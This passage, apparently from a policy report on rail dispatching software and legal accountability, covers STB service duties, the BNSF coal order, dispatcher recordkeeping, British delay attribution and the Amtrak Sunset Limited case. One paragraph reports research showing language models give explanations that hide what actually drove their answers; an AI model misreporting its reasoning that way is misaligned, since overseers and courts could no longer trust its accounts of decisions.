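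Getting the STB to order more cars is much harder than getting it to reject a rule. After a hearing, the board would have to find that the railroad could recover the cost, including a return on its capital, and that the order would not harm the railroad's service or its ability to raise money.

The ban on unreasonable discrimination in § 10741 is a poor fit for a shipper whose train always waits. The section defines discrimination as charging two customers different prices for a like service under similar circumstances, so it does not cover a shipper who pays the same as a rival and waits longer. It also excludes contracts, and it excludes discrimination against another carrier's traffic, so a connecting railroad cannot use it, although § 10742 separately requires equal facilities for exchanging cars. Germany's DB InfraGO has a broader duty not to discriminate.

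Two other provisions fit the shipper's complaint better. Section 10702 requires reasonable practices, and a standing instruction to hold one customer's trains is arguably a practice, though a single meet is not. Under § 11703, the federal government can sue on a shipper's behalf to obtain transportation "on conditions as favorable as" those another customer gets for similar traffic. That wording covers treatment as well as price, but the shipper would have to persuade the government to sue.

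Amtrak's preference is the only duty in the table that deals directly with which train goes first. As of July 2025, the STB had not decided a case under its power to penalise host railroads, according to the Congressional Research Service. The other enforcement route is through the Justice Department, and Buck's *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* records that the department sued Norfolk Southern in July 2024. What preference requires is still in dispute.

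### The BNSF coal order

A shipper can enforce the common carrier obligation without proving why the railroad acted as it did. In June 2023, for example, the Surface Transportation Board ordered BNSF to carry at least 4.2 million tons of Navajo Transitional Energy Company's coal that year, about 23 trains a month, from a mine in Montana to a port in British Columbia (*Navajo Transitional Energy Company, LLC—Ex Parte Petition for Emergency Service Order*, 2023).

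NTEC had asked for 24 trains in February 2023 and got 17. It accused BNSF of favouring rival mines and pressing NTEC to sign a new contract. The board ruled on neither accusation. It started from the principle that a railroad must give a reasonable explanation when it turns down a request for service, and then went through BNSF's explanations: too few crews at Everett, Washington, too few sets of coal cars, limited room at the port, and commitments to other customers.

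BNSF's statements undermined most of these. In late 2022, when it already knew about the crews and the other customers, it was willing to sign a contract for 4.2 to 6 million tons in 2023. Its lawyer agreed that it would not have signed a contract it did not think it could fulfil, and BNSF agreed that nothing had reduced its capacity since. It told the board that it could move roughly 65 coal trains a month to the port, although one of its witnesses had put the actual average for January to April at 79.

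The board concluded that NTEC was likely to win. It ordered BNSF to carry another million tons if enough crews and train sets became available, and to file weekly reports listing every coal train it ran to the port, including trains from rival mines. The board's chairman, Oberman, said in the announcement that a railroad must provide the service a customer requests if it has the capacity (Surface Transportation Board, 2023).

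The evidence was the number of trains requested, the number run and the capacity the railroad admitted having, so nobody needed access to dispatching software. A shipper in a similar position should find out early what volumes the railroad was offering under contract for the same season.

The reasoning is harder to apply to a meet. If BNSF had run all 24 trains but held each for six hours, NTEC would have had to argue that slow service was inadequate service. BNSF could have cited earlier decisions that a railroad need not provide the particular service a shipper prefers. A railroad may also serve its contract customers first if its commitments to them are reasonable. Under § 11101(a), commitments are unreasonable if they leave the railroad unable to meet reasonable requests from other customers. A high priority weight for a contract customer's train is therefore defensible up to a point,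 but the statute gives no formula for finding that point.

The board also remarked that a railroad's self-imposed limits, such as voluntary crew cuts, would probably not automatically excuse a refusal. A planner takes the available crews as given, so an auditor who looked only at the planner would miss this kind of failure.

The order is a weak precedent. It was a preliminary injunction, which the board issues before it has fully heard the case, and two of the five members dissented. Fuchs, one of the dissenters, objected that the record was incomplete and that the order could harm the wider network. The parties then settled. *STB Dismisses BNSF, NTEC Case* (Luczak, 2023) reports that the board dismissed the case in December 2023 and lifted the injunction but declined to erase the decision. Schultz, the other dissenter, complained that the board had never defined capacity or explained how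 to measure it. Without a definition or a measure, the case is harder to use against a planner, because the capacity of a single-track line depends partly on the sequence in which the planner runs trains.

Fuchs became the STB's chairman in January 2025. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 2024 that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a court could decide for itself what a "reasonable request" is. Buck is more hopeful and argues that the obligation survived deregulation in a weakened form and that the few court decisions on it leave room for the board to do more.

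NTEC had also asked for an emergency service order, but the STB found it did not need to consider that request. Under § 11123, the STB can direct which traffic gets priority for 30 days, and can extend the order by up to 240 more days. This is its most direct power over the sequence of trains, but it requires a serious failure of service, so it can't be used for an ordinary grievance.

### Access to another railroad

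A shipper with poor service might prefer a second railroad to a ruling against the first. Under reciprocal switching, the railroad that serves the shipper must hand the shipper's cars to a competitor at an interchange point for a fee. In 2024 the STB adopted a rule that let some shippers ask for this if their service stayed below a set level for 12 weeks. *Federal court vacates STB's reciprocal switching rule* (Stephens, 2025) explains that the rule came out of the service crisis of 2022. The rule, since vacated, would have suited complaints about software well because the shipper could start from measured results.

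The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down that rule on July 8, 2025. According to Sidley (2025), the law firm that represented three of the railroads, the court objected that the rule allowed the STB to order switching without first finding that the shipper's service was inadequate.

An older set of rules requires the shipper to show anticompetitive conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service, few shippers have tried since 1985 and none has succeeded. *STB Proposes to Eliminate Barriers to Competition by Repealing Regulations* (Surface Transportation Board, 2026) announced the board's unanimous vote in January 2026 to propose repealing those rules. After a repeal, the board would decide each request under the statute, which allows switching that is practicable and in the public interest, or necessary for competition. The board accepted reply comments until April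 24, and a shipper planning a petition should check whether the repeal has become final. The repeal would not bring back the 12-week test.

### Why the railroad answers for its software

All the statutory duties in the table fall on the rail carrier. Under § 11704, a carrier is liable for losses that result from its own "act or omission" in violation of the law. Failing to supply cars is an omission whether a clerk, an optimiser or a neural network drew up the allocation. NTEC did not have to identify who at BNSF had decided on 17 trains.

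Under the U.S. Code's *Punishment of corporation for violations committed by certain individuals* (§ 11907), what employees and others acting for a railroad do within the scope of their jobs counts as the railroad's own conduct. Because the section refers to individuals and a program is not one, a railroad might argue that nobody acted when the software made the decision. That argument should fail for a duty to provide service, because the shipper is complaining about service it did not get, and the railroad chose to run its network with that program.

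Air Canada tried a similar argument in 2024, when it told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for wrong advice its website's chatbot had given a passenger about fares. The tribunal treated this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The ruling does not bind American courts, but they seem unlikely to be more sympathetic to a railroad.

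The use of software matters more for penalties. Under § 11901 of the U.S. Code, a railroad that knowingly breaks the law owes the government up to $5,000 per violation, before adjustments for inflation, with each day counted separately. If a program left elevator Z short of cars for 90 days, the maximum before those adjustments would be $450,000. But if no manager looked at the allocation, the government might struggle to prove that the railroad knew. A dated letter from Z would make that much easier, so an outside party should complain in writing even if it expects no answer.

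### What a supplier contract can shift

OptRail and Wabtec sell software to railroads but do not offer transportation to the public, so the STB's service duties don't apply to them. A supplier that ran dispatching on a railroad's behalf might count as the railroad's agent and face penalties for knowing violations. Selling and maintaining software would probably not make a supplier an agent.

The railroad can try to recover its losses from the supplier. Suppose an update deletes a siding from the planner's map, trains wait for weeks, and a shipper wins $2 million from the railroad. If the supplier promised in its contract to cover losses from its errors up to $500,000, the railroad gets that much back and bears the other $1.5 million. The railroad still owes the shipper the full $2 million, because the shipper never signed that contract.

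A contract can also determine whether anyone will be able to explain the decision. The railroad can require the supplier to keep old versions of the program, hand over logs and provide an engineer to testify. If the railroad lets the supplier discard old versions and it does, a court order cannot bring them back.

Suing the supplier directly is unlikely to work in the United States. Courts generally do not compensate someone for purely financial losses if that person has no contract with the careless party. In 1927 the Supreme Court rejected a claim from a company that lost the use of a chartered ship for two weeks because a dry dock damaged the propeller. A shipper is in much the same position when a faulty planner delays the train it is waiting for.

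The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is of limited use for AI freight dispatching. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used exclusively for professional purposes do not count, and the directive's preamble rules out purely economic loss and discrimination as grounds for liability under it. A passenger injured in a collision might use the directive if a defective planner contributed to the crash, but a factory that shut down because its steel arrived three days late could not.

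The factory would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

### The dispatcher and the manager

When a bad plan causes trouble, the dispatcher who accepted it is the easiest person to find. Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over it. In her account, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

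The best reply is that operators sometimes do have control, and that excusing them every time would remove a reason to check the machine. The pilots of Flight 447 made serious mistakes after the autopilot disconnected. Elish's argument is about misplaced blame, so it does not excuse a dispatcher who saw that a plan was bad, had time to change it and let it run. It is hard to tell that dispatcher from one who had 15 seconds and three other conflicts on the screen. An investigator would need to know what the system displayed, for how long, and how the railroad treats people who override it.

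Which dispatcher was involved makes little difference to a shipper's damages claim. A railroad cannot defend itself by saying its dispatcher approved the plan when the dispatcher's conduct counts as its own. The crumple zone is a bigger danger in internal discipline, and in any inquiry that stops once investigators find a human error. A railroad that disciplines the dispatcher but does not change the weights can expect the same delay again.

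The manager who set the weights usually had more control than the dispatcher and more time to think, but personal liability is narrow. An officer who knowingly breaks the law can owe the same penalty as the railroad, and anyone who takes a bribe over car supply can go to prison for up to two years under § 11902. A manager who merely chose bad weights owes the shipper nothing personally. There may also be no single manager who chose them. The sales department may have promised the priority, an engineer may have entered it, and the other weights may be the supplier's defaults, which the railroad is still responsible for choosing to keep.

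Managers matter more as witnesses. In the coal case, BNSF's managers gave sworn statements and its executives answered the board's questions. Contradictions between those answers and BNSF's filings damaged its case. This is close to what Bovens means by having to explain and justify conduct to a forum. An outside party who can question only one person should probably choose the person who approved the weights rather than the person on duty that night.

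### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argues that learning machines can leave nobody to blame. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which requires predicting its behaviour at least roughly. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. It would then be unfair to blame either one, and the machine cannot take the blame. Since Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, he concludes that the gap is real and that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close it.

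Deborah Johnson gives what seems to me the strongest reply, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015).

Johnson argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on what people decide when they design, test and adopt a machine, not on how complicated the machine is. Others can hold a company responsible for choosing to deploy a program it cannot predict.

Johnson's reply is persuasive for the freight systems that railroads are known to use. An optimiser like Union Pacific's follows weights that people set, so the railroad knows its priorities even if a particular plan comes as a surprise. The service duties also don't depend on prediction, so a railroad must supply adequate car service even if it could not have foreseen that its program would leave elevator Z short of cars.

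Matthias could answer that paying damages is not the same as being at fault, and for a learned policy that objection has some merit. If a neural network in a yard sorted one customer's cars last every night, its designers might not have intended or expected it, and the government would have trouble proving a knowing violation. That excuse weakens once somebody reports the pattern, because the railroad can then test the program, restrict it or go back to sorting by hand. If it does none of these, its managers have decided to keep using the program knowing what it does.

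## Collecting the record: what dispatchers leave behind and what a model may not

A shipper who reports a pattern of late trains needs records to prove it, and the railroad holds nearly all of them. Suppose a grain train stood in a siding for 40 minutes one night while an intermodal train went by. Federal law requires the railroad to keep a few facts about that wait. Whether any other evidence is available depends on what the railroad's systems save and how soon the railroad deletes it.

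### The record federal law requires

Almost every US railroad that dispatches trains must keep a "dispatcher's record of train movements" for each dispatching district. The requirement is § 228.17 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in a part mostly about how long railroad employees may work. The government's online text, the eCFR's *Passenger Train Employee Hours of Service; Recordkeeping and Reporting; Sleeping Quarters*, lists ten items:

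1. the timetable in force
2. the place and date
3. the dispatchers and their hours on duty
4. the engineers and conductors and their hours on duty
5. the trains and locomotives
6. the names of stations and offices
7. the distances between stations
8. each train's direction and the time it passed each reporting station
9. when trains arrived at and left each reporting station
10. unusual events that affected trains, and which trains they affected

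The railroad must keep the record for two years and let the FRA inspect and copy it. Anyone who knowingly and willfully falsifies it can go to prison for up to two years, which is a good reason to trust the recorded times.

Most of the list is a century old. According to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2009), the Interstate Commerce Commission prescribed the record and its layout in 1921. The FRA later took over regulating the record and stopped requiring the layout, but in 2009 virtually all railroads with dispatchers still used it. Railroaders call the paper form a train sheet. The record's official purpose is to help FRA and state inspectors check that dispatching offices obey safety law, so nobody designed it to show whether a train's wait was fair.

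The latest change slightly shortened the list of what train dispatchers must record. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Modernizing Dispatcher's Record of Train Movements* (2025), which took effect on July 31, 2025, deleted a reference to the telegraph and ended the duty to note the weather every six hours. The agency did not invite comments, because it considered the telegraph obsolete and weather information easy to find elsewhere. It estimates that railroads make 285,000 of these records a year and that dropping the weather entries cuts the time for each record from an hour to 45 minutes.

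An outside party loses little by this, because it can use weather-service data to test a claim that a storm slowed the trains, and a storm bad enough to disrupt traffic should still be recorded as an unusual event. But the railroad no longer has to go on record that day about what the weather was.

The required items cover who, where and when, but not why. The closest to a reason is "unusual events", which does not cover a routine meet. If the siding is a reporting station, the record would show that the grain train arrived at 1:10, the intermodal train passed at 1:47 and the grain train left at 1:50, but not why the dispatcher chose that order. The record does not have to include either train's length, so it might not even show whether the intermodal train could have fitted in the siding.

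The FRA does require a reason elsewhere in the same part of the code. When a freight crew works more than 12 hours, its hours record must explain why.

A shipper also has two years to file a damages claim with the STB, so a railroad could lawfully discard the record of a late train in the week the claim is due. The shipper should write early and ask the railroad to preserve specific records, because a party that expects a lawsuit generally must not destroy relevant evidence. The regulation gives the shipper no right to see the record. A freedom-of-information request would probably not produce it, because the railroad keeps it at its own offices and does not file it with the FRA. The shipper would need an order from the STB or a court.

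### The other records and the missing reason

A dispatcher's shift leaves several other kinds of evidence, most of which § 228.17 does not require.

| Record | What it can prove | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| System log | When the dispatcher entered each command and when the signals and switches responded | What the dispatcher knew at the time |
| Playback | What the dispatcher's screen showed, and so which options were open | Phone calls and instructions |
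| Voice recording | What dispatchers, crews and managers told one another | Anything said off the recorded line |
| Delay report | How much time a train lost, and the cause its crew or the railroad gave | Whether the dispatcher had a better option |
| Crew hours record | When and where the crew came on and off duty | Why the train was late |
| Car order | How many cars a customer asked for, and when | Why the cars went to somebody else |
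| Service plan | What the railroad intended or promised | What it did |
| Dispatcher's testimony | The reason, as the dispatcher remembers it | Whatever the dispatcher has forgotten or would rather not mention |

These records are most useful together. Suppose the system log shows that the dispatcher set the route into the siding at 12:58. The playback shows that the intermodal train was still 30 miles away, with an empty siding between the two trains. The grain train could have gone on to that siding and probably waited less. Neither record proves this alone, because the log does not show where the other train was and the § 228.17 record does not show when the dispatcher made the choice.

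Playbacks are valuable, but a railroad may not keep them for long. Union Pacific deleted playbacks of how it dispatched Amtrak trains.

An investigator usually has to infer the reason for a decision from tariffs, written priority rules and testimony. For example, a railroad might rank intermodal trains above grain and sell the intermodal customer a premium service under a tariff, and the dispatcher might testify that they followed the ranking. That is decent evidence, but trains below the highest tiers tend to run first come, first served, so a dispatcher who cites the ranking may be describing the policy instead of what happened.

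A dispatcher makes many choices in a shift and may have to explain one of them a year later. Even an honest witness can get the reason wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it. A dispatcher who held a train out of habit could also sincerely give a better-sounding reason.

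Moving records onto computers has sometimes removed useful detail. Train crews used to update their paper hours records during the trip and could add comments. When the railroad CSX developed an electronic version, crews filled it in after the trip and could enter only what the program had fields for. An early version left out details that inspectors regularly used, such as when a crew stopped working on its train and began waiting for a ride. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, railroads held that the regulations did not require this information, and the agency worked with CSX until the system had the necessary fields. These were crews' records, not dispatchers', but a railroad that designs a log for its movement planner must also decide which fields to include.

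### The same meet, decided by software

Now suppose a movement planner put the grain train in the siding. The table compares the record a dispatcher leaves with the records that an optimiser (using the weights from the earlier example) and a learned policy could leave.

| Field | Dispatcher | Optimiser | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains, places and times | In the § 228.17 record | The same | The same |
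| Software version | Of little importance | Easy to record | Easy, if the railroad saves the trained model |
| Priority weights in force | A written ranking, if there is one | Easy: 3 and 10, with the date | None; only the reward used in training |
| Input data | The playback, and what the dispatcher remembers | Easy to save | Easy to save |
| Rejected plans | In the dispatcher's memory, if anywhere | The best alternative, but not all of them | Scores for possible moves, but usually no complete plans |
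| Override | None, as there is no plan to override | Easy, but a person has to give the reason | The same |
| Person who approved it | The dispatcher, or a supervisor who gave the order | Whoever accepted the plan, and whoever set the weights | Whoever accepted the plan, and whoever approved the model for use |
| Reason for the order | Testimony | A cost of 120 against 150 | Not available |

The cost of storage is a poor reason not to keep the inputs. Suppose a railroad plans 12 regions separately, makes a new plan for each every minute, and needs a megabyte to save each plan with its inputs. That comes to 17,280 plans a day and about 12.6 terabytes over two years, which would fit on one large hard drive. A large railroad could afford to store even a hundred times as much.

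The log has to record more than a version number. An optimiser with a time limit may return a different plan on a faster computer, so the log needs the limit, the accepted margin and the plan itself. A learned policy can behave differently after retraining, even on the same data, so the railroad has to keep each version it has used.

Rejected plans are harder to record because an optimiser drops most alternatives before working them out in full. It may never have calculated a complete plan in which the intermodal train waited. For every wait over, say, 30 minutes, the railroad could have the program calculate the best plan with the trains in the opposite order and save its score. If it also saved the unweighted minutes, anyone could see whether the weights had decided which train waited.

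The only name in a log of accepted plans would be the dispatcher's, so the railroad also needs a dated record of each change to the weights and who authorised it.

A system can easily time-stamp an override, but the dispatcher who made it has to supply the reason. Under rules in the eCFR, a railroad that keeps electronic hours records can avoid filing monthly reports of excess hours with the FRA if, among other conditions, its system requires employees to explain any excess and the railroad analyses each case. A dispatching system could likewise require a one-sentence reason for each override, though a busy dispatcher might well enter the same word, such as "traffic", every time. When the dispatcher does nothing, the log should show how long the plan was on the screen and whether the dispatcher could have stopped it.

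With these fields, an optimiser's record of a meet can be better than a dispatcher's. The logged costs show why the intermodal train went first, without relying on anyone's memory, but a manager still has to justify the weights.

A learned policy cannot supply such an explanation, however much data the railroad saves. At the switch, it might have scored "stop" at 0.62 and "continue" at 0.38. The railroad can easily log those scores, but they are not measured in minutes or dollars, and they do not show which facts about the trains produced them.

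A railroad could ask a language model to write an explanation, but it might be no more reliable than the shoppers' reasons for choosing their stockings. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A written explanation from such a model therefore needs to be tested, and the model, unlike a dispatcher, cannot testify under oath.

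### Does the rule cover a movement that software issues?

Section 228.17 applies to train movements under the "direction and control of a dispatcher" who uses a telephone, a radio or another device to handle orders about them. The same part of the code defines a "dispatching service employee" but not a "dispatcher". If planning software sets a route and clears a signal without anyone entering a command, it is unclear whether the railroad has to record the movement.

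A railroad could argue that the record-keeping rule for dispatchers does not cover an AI program, because a program is not a dispatcher. In its 2024 certification rule, the Federal Railroad Administration defined a dispatcher as "any individual who dispatches", and "individual" normally means a person. The record must also include the dispatchers' hours on duty, which would make no sense for software. The record-keeping rule also belongs to a set of regulations meant largely to prevent fatigue.

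The opposite argument is stronger while a dispatcher is on duty. "Direction and control" does not obviously require a keystroke for each movement, and a dispatcher who supervises the planner and can stop it arguably has both. The planner could be one of the devices the dispatcher uses. If such supervision did not count, a railroad could shrink its records by automating more decisions, and inspectors would lose their means of checking a dispatching office just as its methods changed.

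The certification rule gives only weak support to either side. Its definitions apply only to its own part of the code, and the Federal Railroad Administration proposed in May 2026 to rescind the whole rule. Railroad associations back the proposal, but the dispatchers' union, the American Train Dispatchers Association (2026), has objected.

Section 228.17 therefore probably covers a planner like Union Pacific's, because dispatchers still staff the desks. It probably would not cover a district with no dispatcher. The FRA could have settled this in 2025, when it updated the list of devices, but the amendment did not deal with software that issues movements. The agency could still publish an interpretation, and courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rule.

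Winning this argument would help a shipper only a little. The railroad would have to record when the train moved and which dispatcher was on duty, but that dispatcher might have had no part in the decision. An accurate record could then lead an investigator to the wrong person, which is the danger Elish describes.

### How Great Britain assigns each delay

In Great Britain, the record starts with the delay rather than the dispatcher. Network Rail, which runs most of the country's track and signals, must assign each significant delay to a responsible party, and train companies can dispute its decision. The rules are in the Delay Attribution Board's *Delay Attribution Principles and Rules* (2025).

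A computer system called TRUST compares each train's times at a series of recording points with the timetable. If a train is 4 minutes late at one point and 16 minutes late at the next, it has lost 12 minutes between them. When the loss is above a set threshold, the system sends a request for an explanation, normally to a Network Rail control office or signal box. Network Rail staff then assign the delay to an incident. The incident record contains codes for the cause and the responsible organisation, whether that organisation accepts responsibility, and up to 30 lines of text.

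One possible cause of delay is "incorrect regulation", meaning somebody put the trains in the wrong order. If a wrong decision in one area delays a train in the next, the delay is attributed to the area of the signal box where the last incorrect decision was made. British records can therefore identify a dispatching decision as the cause, but § 228.17 has no field for that.

A train company that disagrees can challenge the entry. Under the rail regulator's published procedure (ORR, 2023), the two sides have two working days to agree, unless they decide to take longer. If they cannot, senior managers from each side have up to 20 more working days, and if they also fail to agree, the case can go to the Delay Attribution Board. The board has an independent chair and members from both Network Rail and the train companies (Network Rail, *Delay Attribution Board*). It comes close to Bovens's idea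 of a forum, although the industry supplies most of its members.

Unexplained delays are assigned to Network Rail by default, which gives the organisation with the best access to the evidence a reason to look for it. An American shipper who cannot find out why a train waited will often lose for lack of proof, even though the railroad controls the records.

Under the British system, it also matters less whether a program counts as a dispatcher. The rules include one code for failures of automatic route setting, in which software sets the signals, and another for traffic management errors that give a train the wrong identity. Delays under both codes are attributed to Network Rail by default. If the software worked as designed but put trains in a bad order, the delay would still have to be assigned to a responsible organisation. The board also advises staff to record job titles instead of names,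 which should make it harder to scapegoat the person at the desk.

The rules change often, so anyone who disputes a delay needs the edition in force on the day it happened. The board generally reissues them every April and September. *Amendments to the April 2025 Delay Attribution Principles and Rules* (Dixon, 2025) confirms that the regulator approved more changes in July 2025.

The system has limits. Network Rail's *Railway Performance* explains that the company is assigned delays from weather, trespass and cable theft for regulatory reasons, so being responsible for a delay does not mean being at fault. Delays below the threshold often get no explanation, so a program that held a train for a minute or two at a time could go unnoticed. Someone must also judge that the order was wrong before a delay is recorded as incorrect regulation, and may need the planner's weights and inputs to do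 so.

American railroads could not copy the system unchanged, because it measures delay against a timetable and many of their freight trains do not run to a precise one. It also would not give shippers a direct say, because the disputes are between Network Rail and the train companies. A British factory whose steel arrives late has to raise the matter with its freight company.

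## Reconstructing decisions after the fact: two Amtrak cases

American railroads, unlike Network Rail, do not have to assign each delay to a responsible party, so an investigator has to reconstruct a dispatching decision from whatever records survive. The closest thing to an outside audit was the STB's investigation of the Sunset Limited, an Amtrak train that runs between New Orleans and Los Angeles, mostly on Union Pacific track. The board spent two years on the case and learned how Union Pacific's movement planner ranked Amtrak trains. It then closed the case without a ruling because Amtrak and Union Pacific had settled.

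### The complaint and the STB's questions

The federal standard is for 80 percent of passengers to arrive on time. Amtrak's *Complaint and Petition for Board Investigation and Other Relief*, filed in December 2022, reports that the westbound train's on-time rate was 40, 24, 10 and 11 percent in the four quarters to September 2022, and the eastbound train's was 40, 35, 11 and 7 percent. By Amtrak's count, freight trains interfered more than 15 times on an average trip and delayed passengers by over four hours.

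Amtrak blamed "enterprise-wide dispatching algorithms", among other things, but had little direct evidence about them. It quoted a Union Pacific web page from 2021: "For the most part, train movements are automated using sophisticated algorithms." That page is the clearest published sign that the software usually carries out its plans without waiting for a dispatcher. Amtrak then alleged that the program's priorities followed senior managers' objectives "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove.

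Other allegations concerned decisions that managers make long before two trains meet. Amtrak said that one stretch of more than 450 miles had no siding long enough for a train over 10,000 feet, and that Union Pacific planned poorly for freight crews nearing their legal limit on hours. Union Pacific replied that the Sunset Limited's timetable was unrealistic and that Amtrak refused to change it.

Amtrak's complaint obliged the Surface Transportation Board to investigate, and the board opened the case in July 2023 with *Complaint and Petition of the National Railroad Passenger Corp* (2023). The board would first determine what had caused the delays and whether a railroad had failed to give Amtrak preference. If it found such a failure, it would consider damages in a second stage. To settle arguments over evidence, it borrowed a judge from the federal commission that hears mine safety cases.

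In an appendix to the decision, the board asked Union Pacific and BNSF, which hosts a shorter part of the route, for documents on any computer-assisted dispatching, including systems that only make recommendations. It also told them to explain the rules or algorithms in those systems and to supply a decision tree for each program.

A decision tree suits software that follows fixed rules, but an optimiser compares the total scores of whole plans. A railroad that uses an optimiser could therefore answer a request for a decision tree truthfully without revealing much. The board would have learned more from the priority weights, the lateness thresholds and the saved plans for a few specific nights. It asked Amtrak for the source code behind Amtrak's punctuality figures, but its list did not include the source code for the freight railroads' dispatching software.

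### Explaining 1,087 delays

In February 2024 the Surface Transportation Board picked out 1,087 delays and ordered the railroads to explain the root cause of each. Union Pacific had to account for 991 of them, according to the board's August decision, *Complaint and Petition of the National Railroad Passenger Corp* (2024). The board started with delays from the 20 worst trips in each direction, leaving out isolated delays of less than 15 minutes, delays from speed restrictions, and delays whose cause was already clear from the data and the conductor's notes. It then added every other host delay of 90 minutes or more.

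This was a sensible way to find serious failures, but it could not show how often Union Pacific put freight first on an ordinary day. That would require a random sample of meets, including those on trips that arrived on time. The explanations came from the company under investigation, but Amtrak could compare them with Union Pacific's logs and train sheets, which it had obtained in discovery, the stage of a case in which each side demands evidence from the other.

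The board had planned for discovery to end in December 2023, but the parties asked for eight extensions, which pushed the deadline to August 23, 2024. Union Pacific sent its explanations in three batches, the last on July 24, more than three months after the original due date. By then, the delays were between 19 months and nearly three years old, so few dispatchers could have remembered those nights.

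Union Pacific also complained, reasonably, to the board that it could not feasibly review every delay "to prove the negative" when nobody had defined what counted as a violation. The board gave the railroads another 45 days to reply to Amtrak's arguments, partly because the legal questions were new.

### Playbacks that lasted 99 hours

Playbacks would have been the best evidence of a dispatcher's choice. Amtrak compared them to game tape in sport and said they could show movements missing from other data, such as yard trains and locomotives running alone. Union Pacific first indicated that it would let Amtrak view them at its Omaha offices. Several weeks later it said they were not available and attributed the earlier answer to a misunderstanding. It keeps each playback for only 99 hours, just over four days.

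The period under investigation ended on December 8, 2022, the day Amtrak filed its complaint and asked the board to stop any automatic deletion. On a 99-hour deletion schedule, the last playback from that period disappeared around December 12. The board issued its order to preserve records seven months later.

Union Pacific kept deleting new playbacks after the order. In April 2024 Amtrak asked the board to make Union Pacific explain why the order did not require it to stop. Union Pacific answered that keeping playbacks would need costly storage and processing, and that logs from CADX, its dispatching system, contained the same operating information in detail. It also argued that the order covered only the period under investigation, and that Amtrak could watch Union Pacific's dispatching screens live and make its own recordings.

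The board sided with Union Pacific. It reasoned that a later recording would not help explain a delay from months or years earlier, and that it could investigate thoroughly without the playbacks. It acknowledged that playbacks from the time of the delays, if any had survived, would have clearly shown each decision and its circumstances.

That ruling is defensible on relevance, but it left Union Pacific's claim about its logs untested. If the logs are complete, the railroad could presumably rebuild the dispatcher's screen from them, and deleting the playbacks only makes an investigator's work less convenient. But if the logs omit the movements Amtrak listed, a siding might appear empty in them when it held a string of parked cars. An auditor could check whether the logs are complete by saving a week of playbacks, rebuilding the same week from the logs and comparing the two.

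The argument about cost is weaker if a railroad saves only selected playbacks. It could save one only when a freight train delays an Amtrak train. At the rate of delays in Amtrak's complaint, the Sunset Limited's six trips a week would produce somewhat more than 90 short recordings.

Anyone who wants a Union Pacific playback has about four days to ask for it in writing, and the railroad may still refuse. Ordinary dispatching records last longer. Amtrak pointed to an STB rule that requires host railroads to keep dispatchers' sheets and similar records for three years. That is a year longer than the FRA requires, and it leaves some margin for anyone who has two years to file a damages claim.

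### Marked "Highly Confidential"

Union Pacific labelled its entire explanation of the delays "Highly Confidential", a category meant for competitively sensitive information. The Surface Transportation Board objected that no other party, including the other large freight railroads, had redacted its explanations. It ordered Union Pacific to resubmit its explanation by September 9, 2024, redacting only what qualified and giving reasons. A year earlier, the Board had made the railroad justify marking station names as confidential. Union Pacific had cited infrastructure security and commercial concerns.

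Under the board's protective order, Union Pacific could also decide whether particular Amtrak employees could see material labeled highly confidential. Amtrak's outside lawyers might therefore have had to judge whether a meet was reasonable without showing the details to the Amtrak employees who run trains.

The order to resubmit opened little of the record to the public. Amtrak made its main argument in a 136-page statement that October, but the public version blacked out every Union Pacific statement it relied on (Lassen, 2024, *Amtrak says Union Pacific could address most causes for Sunset Limited delays*). It even hid the number of sidings on parts of the line, which the public could find out fairly easily. The board had expected to discuss the causes of the delays in a public decision, but it never issued one.

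### Two kinds of train with the same top number

According to the public record, Union Pacific told the board in September 2023 that its "Movement Planner algorithm" gave the highest number to both Amtrak trains and its own premium intermodal trains. The board directed both companies to address how, if at all, it should analyse this practice when deciding whether Amtrak had received preference.

If the number works as a priority weight, the answer matters a lot. Suppose both trains have a weight of 10, and the Amtrak train would lose 12 minutes in a siding while the intermodal train would lose 20. The weighted delays are 120 and 200, so the planner makes the Amtrak train wait. With equal weights, the train that would lose less time always waits, and the Amtrak train's legal status has no effect. A short passenger train fits into almost any siding and gets moving again quickly, so it may often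 lose less time.

A weight of 20 for Amtrak would reverse the order in this example, because the penalty for holding its train would then be 240. But no ordinary weight guarantees that Amtrak goes first. Even at 100, the planner would delay the Amtrak train by a minute (a penalty of 100) to save the intermodal train an hour (a penalty of 600). To guarantee that Amtrak goes first, a railroad would have to enter that rule as a hard constraint.

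Union Pacific's public statement covers only the ranking. The formula might use the number differently, and a dispatcher might override the result, so the tie in ranking does not prove that any particular Amtrak train waited for an intermodal one. An investigator would need the saved plan, or a replay of it with a higher number for Amtrak, to prove that.

### What does preference require?

Amtrak told the board that its train must go first in every dispatching decision, except in an emergency, and that every part of a host railroad's operations must advance that priority. Mathews (2024) reported for the Rail Passengers Association, in *UP Can Fix Sunset Preference Problems, Amtrak Tells STB*, that Amtrak also asked the board to require dispatching software to reflect its right to preference. This was one of 19 recommendations, the first of which was that railroads should not run freight trains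 too long for the available sidings where they expect an Amtrak train.

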